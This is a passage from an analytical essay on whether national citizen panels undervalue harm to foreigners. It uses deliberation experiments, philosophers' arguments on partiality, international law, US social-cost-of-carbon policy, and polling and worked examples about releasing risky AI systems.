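- **Information only:** people could read and watch the same material, or skip it.

Averaged over 41 survey questions, private thought raised scores by 3.3 percentage points compared with information only, and discussion raised them by 5.8. Discussion was clearly better than private thought at making people feel satisfied and enthusiastic, and at making them feel they had changed their minds. It wasn't better at teaching them facts. Knowledge rose by 4 points after discussion and 7 after private thought, a difference that could be due to chance. People in the discussion groups had to turn up at a fixed time, so the least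 interested probably dropped out. Minozzi and colleagues adjusted for this using age, education, party and other characteristics.

Muradova's experiment in Britain separated reading from talking more directly. One group read a short article and then discussed assisted dying, a second group only read the article, and a control group did neither. On a scale of how much people said they had weighed both sides, the reading-only group scored 0.50 standard deviations above the control group, and the discussion group scored 0.59 above it. The difference between reading only and also talking wasn't statistically significant, but with only 37 people in the discussion group, the study could have missed a moderate one. The benefit of reading is also uncertain, because the original analysis, which used five survey questions, found no significant effect of either reading or talking. The effects became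 significant in a later analysis that dropped two questions because they didn't fit with the other three.

Most of the change can also come before anybody speaks. Minozzi and colleagues describe Goodin and Niemeyer's case study of a citizens' jury, in which attitudes changed most before deliberation. The European poll on admitting Ukraine and the German experiment on voting rights followed much the same pattern.

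Deliberation can probably correct beliefs about foreigners without much conversation. Talk adds engagement, and engaged people may read the briefing more carefully or take the vote more seriously. But none of these experiments measured w or even asked about people abroad, so we don't know whether an hour of talk does more for an evacuee in Fukuoka than an hour of reading.

### How the remit decides which causes operate

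The remit affects which of these causes apply, mainly by determining what members read, whom they hear from and whose side they think they are on.

| Cause | When the remit brings it into play | Must foreign victims be present or vividly described? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting beliefs | when it covers effects abroad, so that organisers brief members on them | no, figures can be enough |
| Imagining another's position | when it leaves room for witnesses or stories from abroad | yes, in most cases |
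| Giving reasons | always, but it helps foreigners mainly if their interests count as a reason | no, though their presence may change which reasons people offer |
| Speaking for the nation | when it asks what is best for the country, or sets the country against a rival | no |
| Drifting to extremes | when it calls for a joint decision, especially in like-minded groups | no |

The remit for deliberation on the Korean reactors can affect whether members consider harm in Japan, even if the same people are chosen by lot, with the same w. If the government asks how the country can secure cheap and reliable power, the organisers have no reason to include an estimate of how many people in Japan might have to evacuate. Members can't correct a belief about a harm that nobody mentions, and the question encourages them to see their job as protecting the national interest. If the government asks whether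 the reactors are acceptable to everyone they might affect, the organisers have good reason to include the estimate in the briefing and invite a speaker from Fukuoka.

Even under a neutral remit, people at home have an advantage because some of them will be on the panel, as people from France's overseas departments were. In the Irish discussions of ageing, many of the personal stories came from members who had looked after elderly relatives, and a Korean panel will include people with family near the reactors. To help the panel consider people in Fukuoka, organisers can invite a witness or use a veil-of-ignorance exercise, in which people choose without knowing which country they will live in. Otherwise the panel will hear about the 7.9 million people in Japan only as a number, if at all.

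## Is it a mistake to give compatriots' safety more weight?

Whether a panel undervalues harm to foreigners depends on how much weight that harm should get. Philosophers disagree about whether a country may put its own citizens first when it gives help. They disagree much less about serious harm, because even a leading defender of national partiality thinks a country must not violate foreigners' basic rights to benefit its own people. A w of 0.6 might therefore be reasonable in an aid budget but a mistake in a decision about radioactive fallout.

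### Why compatriots might come first

The philosopher Peter Singer's best-known argument starts with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone thinks a passer-by should wade in to help, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argues that a child dying of hunger on another continent has just as strong a claim to help, because neither distance nor nationality changes what a life is worth. Impartialists like Singer give a foreigner's life the same value as a compatriot's, so for them w is 1. They can still accept that governments should mostly look after their own citizens, if everyone does better under that arrangement.

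Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, recalls a case from the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin. A house is on fire, and you can save either a great public benefactor or your own mother. Godwin would save the benefactor. Few people can accept that, and many think the example refutes impartialism. But it gives less support to favoring compatriots because, as Goodin notes, arguments from close personal attachment apply only weakly, if at all, to people who merely share a country.

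David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, defends giving priority to compatriots on grounds that don't depend on personal closeness. In his overview of *Strangers in Our Midst*, he argues that a government may give its own members' interests more weight because membership of a political community creates obligations. According to a summary of his *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), he also argues that nations are valuable in themselves and help people pursue shared projects such as social justice. Miller still holds that all human beings have equal moral worth. A government must respect foreigners' human rights, and must give them relevant reasons if it withholds benefits that go beyond those rights. His theory doesn't include a number for w, and Gillian Brock objects in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) that he doesn't make clear how strong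 the duties to help foreigners are.

Goodin explains the priority differently. If a hundred people on a beach all try to rescue one swimmer, they'll get in each other's way, so it makes sense to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is everyone's general duty to save lives, assigned to one person. Goodin thinks countries work in much the same way, with each government assigned to protect a particular group of people.

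Dividing responsibility for people among states gives a government good reason to concentrate on its own citizens, but only while everyone else has a capable protector too. If a state can't or won't protect its people, everybody becomes responsible for them. Goodin thinks the existing division is so imperfect that it is often wrong to put compatriots first.

### Aid and harm

Goodin also noticed that states may do things to their citizens that they may not do to foreigners. He used established legal principles as a rough guide to what people consider right. A state can conscript its citizens and tax them while they live abroad. It can dam a river even if this disadvantages its own people downstream, or let a factory's fumes damage their property, but it may not do either to people across a border.

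One of his examples is close to the Korean case. When he wrote, American law limited a nuclear plant operator's liability to $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread fallout into Canada, international law wouldn't have recognised that limit for Canadian victims.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that citizenship makes every duty stronger. If it did, poisoning a compatriot's air would be worse than poisoning a foreigner's. Goodin considered whether citizenship might instead work like a club, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Outsiders get none of the benefits, so the club mustn't make them bear its burdens. But he rejected this as a full account of citizenship, because many countries deny full membership to migrant workers who contribute a great deal, and rightly keep as members people with severe disabilities who will always need more than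 they can give back.

A rule that lets a state allow a harm at home but not the same harm abroad implies a w above 1 if taken literally, but that probably overstates the point because the two situations differ. Citizens who breathe the fumes may also get jobs from the factory, and they can vote against the government that licensed it. The legal rules may also reflect states' wish to keep neighbours out of their affairs more than any view about what individual foreigners are owed.

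Miller, who defends partiality toward compatriots, reaches a similar conclusion about harm. According to the summary of his 2005 article, duties not to harm require strict impartiality, and even large benefits for compatriots can't justify violating foreigners' basic rights, but duties to help allow giving compatriots extra weight. In his lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), he assumed that continuing to emit greenhouse gases at the then-current rate would seriously harm many people, and that there is a basic obligation to avoid this.

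Singer, Miller and Goodin therefore give a panel much the same advice about serious harm, for different reasons. They agree only about threats to life, health and basic subsistence, so a partialist could still discount a loss of tourist income in Fukuoka. The war surveys suggest that ordinary people don't reliably make this distinction.

### When the harm is only a risk

The panellists in Cheonan were choosing whether to produce electricity in a way that carried a small chance of sending caesium to Japan. A rule against ever exposing foreigners to danger would also forbid air travel, shipping and much of industry. So the duty not to harm has to become a duty not to impose unreasonable risks, and deciding what is reasonable usually means comparing the risk with the benefits.

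Some of those benefits may go to foreigners. A reactor that replaces a coal plant, for instance, slows warming everywhere. The approval rule then needs a second weight:

**Approve if B + a × G > H + w × F**

G is the benefit to foreigners, and a is the weight the panel gives that benefit. As before, B is the benefit at home, H is the harm at home and F is the harm abroad. In the Kori-3 simulation, H is the risk of displacement for 5.4 million people, and F is the same risk for 9.7 million. Suppose, for illustration, that B is worth as much as sparing 12 million people at home that risk, and G as much as sparing 4 million people abroad.

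| How the panel treats foreigners | a | w | Benefits (millions) | Harms (millions) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counts them equally | 1 | 1 | 16 | 15.1 | approve |
| discounts their benefits and harms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 10.3 | approve |
| discounts only their benefits | 0.5 | 1 | 14 | 15.1 | refuse |

The panel in the last row follows Miller's distinction between help and harm, and it is more cautious than the impartial panel. A panel can favour compatriots when giving aid and still refuse a project that an impartialist would approve, so giving foreigners too little weight doesn't always expose them to too much risk.

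The result also depends on who gets the foreign benefits. If the same 9.7 million people gain from the reactor, it seems fair to subtract their benefit from their risk before applying any weights. That leaves a net foreign harm of 5.7 million, and the panel in the last row would approve after all, by 12 million to 11.1 million. But if slower warming mostly helps Bangladesh while the fallout threatens Japan, subtracting one from the other means people in Fukuoka bear a risk for somebody else's gain. An impartialist who cares only about the total would allow that, but someone who thinks each person has a right not to be endangered might not.

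Reciprocity could make the risk easier to defend. Japan has reactors of its own, and if the two countries expose each other to similar dangers and both get electricity, people in Fukuoka are a little more like members of Goodin's club. This argument wouldn't apply to a country that has no reactors but lies downwind of another country's.

Whether a government intends harm affects how much we blame it, but doesn't change what an evacuee loses. When harm is unintended, it can also be harder to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. Miller describes climate damage both as harm that we inflict and as an indirect violation of human rights through a failure to act. A government that wanted to discount the damage could choose the second description, since partialists let governments favor compatriots more when giving help than when avoiding harm. That choice seems hard to justify when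 the government's own power stations produce the emissions.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law also treats the two duties differently. The duty to prevent harm goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, a dispute between the United States and Canada over fumes from a Canadian smelter. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

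In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to climate change. It rejected some states' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another, and that climate change was too cumulative and global to count. The Court held that a state's activities can fall under the duty even if they are insignificant on their own, because many small contributions together can cause significant harm.

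A state must use all means reasonably available to prevent the harm, a standard called due diligence. This can include assessing risks and consulting other states. Because this is a duty of conduct, a state doesn't breach it merely because harm occurs. The Court combined probability with severity, much as the approval rule does, so the more likely and severe the possible harm, the more care a state must take. What it must do also depends on its capabilities.

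The opinion was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history, according to the American Society of International Law. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes that it isn't binding on states. But the Court was interpreting customary law, which applies to countries whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

The duty to help is less definite. Goodin wrote that states have no legal duty to assist needy people abroad unless they have agreed to one by treaty. The Paris Agreement obliges rich countries to provide climate finance to developing countries but doesn't specify an amount, although the Court held that the level must allow countries to achieve the treaty's goals.

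None of this gives a value for w. But a government can't properly assess a risk to its neighbours without estimating F, so it seems unable to meet the duty if it leaves F out of its calculations altogether.

### What American agencies count

The United States has repeatedly changed how much its agencies count harm to people in other countries. Since 2008 they have used estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The main dispute is whether these estimates should include damage in other countries.

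| Administration | Whose damage counts | Approximate value per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | the whole world's | $42 |
| Trump, first term | the United States' | $5 |
| Biden | the whole world's | $190 |
| Trump, second term | the United States', unless a law requires more | no dollar value |

The headline figure of $5 comes from Living on Earth's *Trump Ignores Social Cost of Carbon*, and the headline range of $42 to $190 comes from The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a critic of the method, reports Obama-era estimates of $26 to $95 for a ton emitted in 2050 and argues that such models are too sensitive to their assumptions.

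The $5 figure is about an eighth of the $42 one, but that ratio isn't the share of the damage that falls on Americans, because the figures also differ in how they treat time. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric to Side Burner* explains that the 2003 guidance focused on domestic effects and called for annual discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The Obama administration departed from it on both points. At 3 per cent, $100 of damage in 50 years counts as about $23 today, and at 7 per cent as about $3. That discount applies to Americans and foreigners alike, so the gap between the official figures doesn't measure w.

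A domestic figure counts damage abroad only where it also affects Americans. Its defenders can say that a government works for its own citizens, as a lawyer works for a client. Goodin would reply that such one-sided advocacy is acceptable only if everyone has a capable advocate, and Bangladesh's government can't protect its people from American emissions. Even a government with a w of zero might prefer the global figure if using it persuaded other countries to count the damage their emissions do in America.

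The current policy excludes more than harm to foreigners. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Clark, the White House's acting regulatory chief, defended the domestic focus as a way to "prioritize the interests of the American people". He also told agencies not to put a dollar value on climate damage, even where a court had required them to quantify emissions, saying the uncertainties were too great. The dollar comparison therefore omits flood damage to a farm in Iowa as well as to one in Bangladesh. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped to introduce the measure, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range, but leaving the damage out has the same effect on the total as assuming it is zero.

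The Environmental Protection Agency soon followed the new approach. Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the agency's analysis of a proposal to scrap carbon limits for power plants put no value on the climate damage.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, its formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which had been the legal basis for regulating them. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the agency now reads "air pollution" in the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution with local or regional effects. It also argues that emissions from any one American sector are too small a share of the world total to justify regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the International Court's view that small contributions count. The World Resources Institute's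 *EPA Repeals Legal Basis for Regulating Greenhouse Gases* reports that health, scientific and environmental groups quickly sued over the repeal, and that the United States withdrew from the UN climate convention early in 2026.

### Who settles what the duty requires?

A panel could agree that serious harm abroad counts in full and still not know how safe a reactor must be, or how fast its country should cut emissions. Tanasoca and Dryzek, in *Determining Vaccine Justice in the Time of COVID-19*, argue that duties of global justice stay too vague to act on until the public has deliberated about them.

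Tanasoca and Dryzek's main example is a proposal by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues for limiting national priority in the pandemic. A country could keep enough vaccine to hold deaths at a "noncrisis" level, provided it also maintained reasonable public health restrictions. Emanuel's group suggested setting that level at roughly the number of deaths in a bad but not terrible flu year. Tanasoca and Dryzek reply that a community could just as reasonably choose its pre-COVID-19 death rate as the threshold, which would entitle it to more doses. People also disagree about which restrictions are reasonable. Tanasoca and Dryzek want citizens to deliberate about these choices, partly because a democracy can't easily give doses away if most of its voters object.

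Climate targets leave just as much room for disagreement. Miller considers dividing the burden by past emissions, or giving everyone in the world an equal right to emit. He prefers a principle of equal sacrifice, under which every country that has overcome widespread poverty, or could do so, bears the same cost per person. He wants an international agreement to set each country's target, and would leave citizens to debate how to meet it. The British climate assembly also debated how to meet a target that others had set, in its case the British Parliament. Tanasoca and Dryzek would give citizens a larger role by having them help decide where national priority should end.

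People who would have to pay may interpret the duty as requiring little of them. Tanasoca and Dryzek warn that governments and lobby groups favour whichever idea of justice suits them, and think the people affected should take part as well. Whether those people should also have a vote is a matter of panel design. Miller sees the same self-interest in climate negotiations, but thinks that having to argue from principles at least rules out the crudest demands, because no country can expect others to accept "we do nothing, and everyone else does something" as fair.

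There must also be limits on what deliberation can settle. If every panel decision were automatically just, no panel could ever undervalue foreigners. It makes more sense to let citizens choose among reasonable interpretations. A Korean panel could debate whether to require a stronger containment building or a fund for Japanese victims, but its vote couldn't justify giving no weight to the safety of people in Fukuoka.

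Citizens probably have more freedom to decide about rescuing people abroad than about harms their own country causes, such as fallout from South Korea's reactors. Miller argues in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (2007) that citizens could reasonably refuse to authorise their government to intervene in foreign civil wars in general, and insist on judging each case by its risks and benefits. Soldiers might die, and the country might face reprisals over a conflict it didn't cause.

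## Would a national AI panel undervalue a catastrophe that falls mainly on foreigners?

A national panel could easily approve an AI system that endangers mainly foreigners when it would refuse the same danger at home. But the vote alone wouldn't show whether members underestimated the danger or didn't care about foreigners, and underestimation looks at least as likely. The panels that have met on AI so far mostly discussed other topics, such as jobs, chatbots and consumer protection. What they said about people abroad depended a lot on what the organisers had asked.

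### What citizen panels on AI have said

In early November 2023, while the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, eleven people from across England spent a week learning about AI and talking to experts. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists their seven recommendations. The first was to set up a global governing body that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, with cooperation between regulators, including those in the global south. The members also said they had wanted to hear more that week about practical safety systems in case AI becomes a weapon of mass destruction.

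Someone who cares only about Britain could also want a global body, because dangerous AI built elsewhere can harm Britain. That concern doesn't explain including the global south as well, since most countries there build no advanced AI. But the evidence is one line from eleven people who had spent the week following a summit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that 28 countries signed the summit's declaration on catastrophic risks, so the members had almost certainly come across the idea of international cooperation.

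In Belgium, 60 citizens chosen by lot met over three weekends in early 2024 to advise on how the EU should approach AI. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), issued by Belgium's EU presidency, they wrote under the heading "Leave no one behind" that they didn't want any European citizens to be left behind. Belgians make up less than 3 per cent of the EU's population, so nearly all the people this statement covers are foreigners to the panel, but it doesn't cover anyone outside the EU.

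People outside the EU appear in the Belgian report mostly as competitors or threats. The members worried about foreign monopolies, cyberattacks from unfriendly countries and deepfakes spread by foreign powers. They wanted Europe to compete with other major powers and strengthen its cyber defences. But one of their nine main messages was that the EU should take the initiative on global agreements, and they weighed AI's environmental harms against its benefits "for humanity". According to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, one panellist was heartened that everyone had thought about under-represented groups and not only themselves, but didn't say whether those groups included anyone abroad.

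American consultations have had narrower subjects. In October 2025 a Deliberative Poll brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says they discussed the proposals in a Colorado consumer law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. An algorithm that wrongly refuses a loan to someone in Denver harms that person, so participants had little reason to think about foreigners.

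California, home to several of the companies that build the most advanced AI, asked a broader question in a 2026 online consultation. Every resident could take part, so it wasn't a mini-public. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Accountability for harm could cover victims abroad, but none of the themes mentions them. Governor Newsom said the aim was a technology that "keeps Californians at the center of the decisions ahead".

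Some companies have consulted people in several countries about AI. Tech Policy Press describes two forums in which 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India, discussed chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes a later forum, involving Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, on questions that companies face while developing agents. Forums meant to help companies decide how their assistants should behave provide little evidence about whether Germans, for example, would accept a risk to Indians.

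In all these cases, members' concern extended about as far as the question they were asked. The English panel met alongside a world summit and recommended a global body, while the Belgian panel advised the EU and worried about Europeans. A handful of panels in different countries isn't enough to establish that the question caused the difference. But the Belgian report is poor evidence that Belgians care only about other Europeans, because the government had asked the panel about Europe.

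### Slowing down when China might not

Opinion polls come closer to the choice a panel would face, because several ask whether to slow AI even if that disadvantages the country in some way. Americans mostly favour caution. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent would put speed first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half say the same about competing with China.

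Caution gets somewhat less support when a question mentions falling behind. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 48 per cent favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31 per cent favoured continuing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the same poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

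In other polls, many people still favoured limits on AI when they considered competition with China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. America's New Majority Project asked people how fast AI should be developed, before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The share who wanted it developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, but 50 per cent still wanted limits.

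Hardly any of this is evidence about w, the weight people give to harms to foreigners. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful approach was meant to manage potential risks "to the U.S.", so someone with a w of zero could choose it. The Politico question was about the destruction of humanity, in which Americans would die too. To measure w, a poll would have to vary whether the victims of an AI disaster lived in, say, Ohio or Nigeria.

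Questions about working with other countries are slightly more revealing, and the answers depend on the wording. Fox News (2026) found 51 per cent of voters in favour of coordinating AI rules with other countries and 49 per cent in favour of acting independently. A month later, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll for an American advocacy group, found 55 per cent in favour of shared safety standards and 26 per cent against, or 68 to 32 without the undecided. AIPI compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and gave arguments on both sides, including the objection that China would carry on without restrictions.

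*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. The Chinese preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The United States and China build most of the advanced AI, so their panels would be making decisions for everyone else. These results don't prove that Brazilians care more about foreigners, though. If dangerous AI comes from abroad, a Brazilian who cares only about Brazil should want a say in how other countries regulate it.

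Many Americans expect AI to make things worse for people in poorer countries. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 51 per cent said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7 per cent said it would narrow it. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to expect a wider gap (62 against 46 per cent) and to say it was very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI (50 against 39 per cent). These may not be the same graduates, but the figures are a reason not to assume that people who foresee harm abroad will want their own country to hold back.

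### Where the victims would live

For almost any country, a worldwide disaster would fall mainly on foreigners. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population and the United Kingdom less than 1 per cent. If an AI disaster killed people everywhere at the same rate, about 96 per cent of the dead would be foreigners to an American panel. Differences in defences and health care could raise or lower that share.

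Cyberattacks are one way damage could concentrate abroad. An AI system that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. A bank with its own security team may install a fix within days, while a clinic with old computers and no technician may never do so. Something similar happened without AI in May 2017, when the malicious program WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries. It used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and built into a hacking tool, which someone then stole and published. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The United States suffered fairly little damage, but hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments, so a country's wealth is only a rough guide to how much an attack will harm it.

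An engineered disease could also do more harm in some places than in others. If AI helped someone make a dangerous virus, the virus would probably reach every country, but vaccines and intensive care would not. Rich countries got most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, yet the United States recorded roughly a sixth of the world's reported COVID-19 deaths, four times its share of the population. That share was high partly because poor countries failed to record many of their deaths and because Americans are older than most of the world. A virus that was most dangerous to children would have a very different pattern of deaths. A panel therefore can't assume that a pandemic would mostly kill foreigners in countries with weak health systems.

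Military AI is the clearest case of harm abroad, because armies mostly aim at foreigners. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Respondents didn't oppose military AI in principle. To the researchers' surprise, people who thought AI was riskier supported its military use more, perhaps because they wanted their own side to have something so dangerous.

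The loss of human control over AI could be different. If AI systems killed everyone, every country would lose its whole population, so how much a panel's members cared about foreigners would hardly affect its decision. AIPI's question grouped cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control as risks that don't stop at national borders. That is true of all three, but a country with good defences might withstand a cyberattack that crippled its neighbours. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but one of the university's computer scientists said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

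### 300 lives at home and 10 million at risk

Suppose a panel has to decide whether its country should release an AI system for medical research. The release would save 300 lives at home, but it would also create a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses the system to cause a disaster that kills 10 million people, 5 per cent of them at home. The numbers are invented, but the home share is close to the American share of the world's population.

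The expected number of deaths is 10 million divided by 10,000, or 1,000, of which 50 are at home and 950 abroad. Under the approval rule, B > H + w × F, the panel should approve if:

**300 > 50 + w × 950, which means w < 250 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.26**

An impartial panel would refuse, because it expects to lose 1,000 lives to save 300. A panel that valued a foreigner's life at 0.6 of a compatriot's, the average that the $1,000 task implied, would count the loss as 620 deaths and also refuse. A panel would approve only if it valued a foreigner's life at about a quarter of a compatriot's or less.

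If half of the deaths were at home, the expected toll there would be 500, and even a panel with a w of zero would refuse. A 30 per cent share would be enough for a tie. Foreigners are therefore safest when the panel's own country shares the danger. Ignorance about where the victims live can also protect them. Members who hear "10 million deaths" and assume that half would be at home will refuse, whatever they think of foreigners. If they then learn from a careful briefing paper that 95 per cent of the victims would live abroad, some of them may change their vote to yes.

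The probability matters just as much as w, and nobody knows it with any precision. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths at home | Expected deaths abroad | The panel approves if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 95 | w is anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 25 | 475 | w is below 0.58 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 950 | w is below 0.26 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 1,900 | w is below 0.11 |
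| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 9,500 | never |

A member with a w of 1 who thinks the chance is 1 in 40,000, when it is really 1 in 10,000, expects 250 deaths in total. That is fewer than the 300 lives saved, so she approves. She votes the same way as someone who knows the true chance and has a w of 0.2. A member with a w of 0.6 would approve after an even smaller error, because any estimate below about 1 in 21,000 is enough. Estimates of AI risk vary by far more than this. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, while more than a third didn't see even a moderate risk.

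Indifference to foreign deaths can still change the decision over a wide range of probabilities. An impartial panel refuses once the chance of catastrophe is above 3 in 100,000, while a panel with a w of zero refuses only above 60 in 100,000. Between those thresholds, the decision depends on w. The upper threshold is 20 times the lower because the ratio is 1 divided by the home share of the deaths, which is 5 per cent. The ratio would be 2 if half of the victims were at home, and 100 for a small country whose people would make up 1 per cent of the dead.

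Even an American panel that ignored foreigners completely would refuse any chance of human extinction above roughly one in a million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means about 34,000 expected deaths in the United States alone, over a hundred times the benefit.

Suppose the release would also save 600 lives in other countries. An impartial panel would still reject it, since it would expect 1,000 deaths and only 900 lives saved. But a panel that discounts foreigners' benefits and harms at the same rate would approve it at any w below 0.71. At 0.6, it would count 660 lives saved against 620 lost, so a moderate discount that didn't change the first decision would change this one.

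### Would a refusal prevent the disaster?

The calculation so far assumes that nothing dangerous happens if the panel refuses. A member who thinks China will release a similar system anyway may see little point in refusing, even if she cares about foreigners as much as anyone.

How much this weakens the case for refusing depends on the kind of danger. If one release anywhere would give criminals a dangerous ability, refusing helps only if nobody else releases a system with that ability. With a 70 per cent chance that another country will, the panel's refusal prevents 300 expected deaths instead of 1,000. An impartial panel would then be indifferent between approving and refusing, and above 70 per cent it would approve. But if each system carries its own separate chance of an accident, refusing still removes all the risk from the panel's own country's system, even if another country releases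 one.

"They will do it anyway" is a strong argument when the risk is stolen or copied abilities but a weak one when the risk is an accident, and public arguments about the race with China tend to blur this distinction. A panel that hears only the slogan may treat both risks the same way, and an observer could mistake its approval for a low w.

Refusing may also change what the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that countries could agree out of self-interest to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), because governments increasingly believe uncontrolled AI would do serious harm. If one country's restraint makes such an agreement more likely, a refusal could prevent more than the 1,000 deaths from its own system. Such an agreement would protect foreigners even if no one cared about them, but only from disasters that governments fear for their own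 people.

### How far evidence from aid, climate and war carries over

The climate assemblies are probably the best guide because emissions, like the release of an AI system, bring benefits at home and do unintended harm abroad. The German assembly, whose remit mentioned other countries, voted to spend carbon revenue on damage around the world. An AI panel with a similar remit might also consider harm abroad. But it would have to judge a disaster that has never happened, while climate damage is visible and scientists publish estimates of it.

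Secrecy makes it harder for panel members to judge the probability of a catastrophe. The best evidence about what a new system can do often comes from tests inside the company that built it, or from government tests of whether it could help someone make a weapon, and neither the company nor the government is likely to publish everything. A company that wants approval also has a reason to play down the danger. Citizens have noticed the problem. One participant in the California consultation wanted to make AI companies "open up their black box", and the English panel suggested that AI models should have something like an aircraft's flight recorder. If members can't check the estimate themselves, their votes will partly reflect how much they trust whoever supplies it.

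Evidence on aid is a poorer guide because it is about giving, so the weight of 0.6 could be too low or too high for a decision about harm. Self-interest could lead panellists to approve an AI system, since they might one day need a treatment it discovers. But many Americans currently expect little benefit from AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, more people thought it would do harm than good in their daily lives. A panel that expected little benefit at home would find it easy to reject the system.

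The war surveys, with median weights of about 0.4 and 0.025, apply mainly if the victims live in a rival country, because an American's wish to punish Iran wouldn't extend to a hospital patient in Ghana. Rivalry could also make panel members see themselves as competing on their country's behalf. When AIPI asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71 per cent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 per cent chose giving developers freedom to innovate. The question didn't offer safety as an option, so the result doesn't show that people would put winning ahead of preventing a disaster.

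None of the earlier studies asked citizens to weigh a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths. Some people treat such a chance as zero, and others think only about the 10 million. Panel members who treat it as zero would approve the release even if every victim were a compatriot, so they wouldn't be discounting foreigners. Their neglect would still hurt mostly foreigners, because most of the victims would live abroad. Numbness to large numbers would also hurt mostly foreigners without being a discount on them.

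### Why a panel might neglect foreigners

The best argument that a national panel would neglect harm to foreigners starts with who writes its question. A government competing with China would probably ask how the country can benefit from AI safely. The speakers would come from the country's own companies, universities and security agencies, and no panel member would live in a country that stood to suffer more than the panel's own. In the consultations so far, people stayed close to the territory they were asked about, even the Californians, who were invited to raise anything.

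The Politico poll gives a second reason. Americans were split over slowing down to reduce a risk to all of humanity, themselves included, if it might mean falling behind. They seem unlikely to accept the same sacrifice for a disaster that would mostly spare them. Some who objected may have believed that slowing down wouldn't work while China carried on, but a panel could believe that too.

Members could also neglect foreigners and still feel that they had behaved decently. If they see their job as advising their government about their own country, they may think that other governments should look after other people. Goodin replies that this works only if everyone has a capable protector. His reply applies with some force to AI, because a government in a poor country can do little about a system that an American company releases. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier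 AI*, wants the pace to be decided instead by a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of national governments.

### Why it might not

The case against is that the median member in the worked example would approve only if their w was below 0.26, whereas the median respondent in the $1,000 task probably divided the money equally or nearly so. Deliberation also seems more likely to raise concern for foreigners slightly than to lower it. If the briefing estimates the danger fairly, most panels drawn from such a population should refuse.

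Rivalry may also matter less to citizens than to politicians. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that 62 per cent of Americans didn't expect to be worse off themselves if China became the more powerful country. People who think this have less reason to accept a risk to anyone, at home or abroad, to stay ahead.

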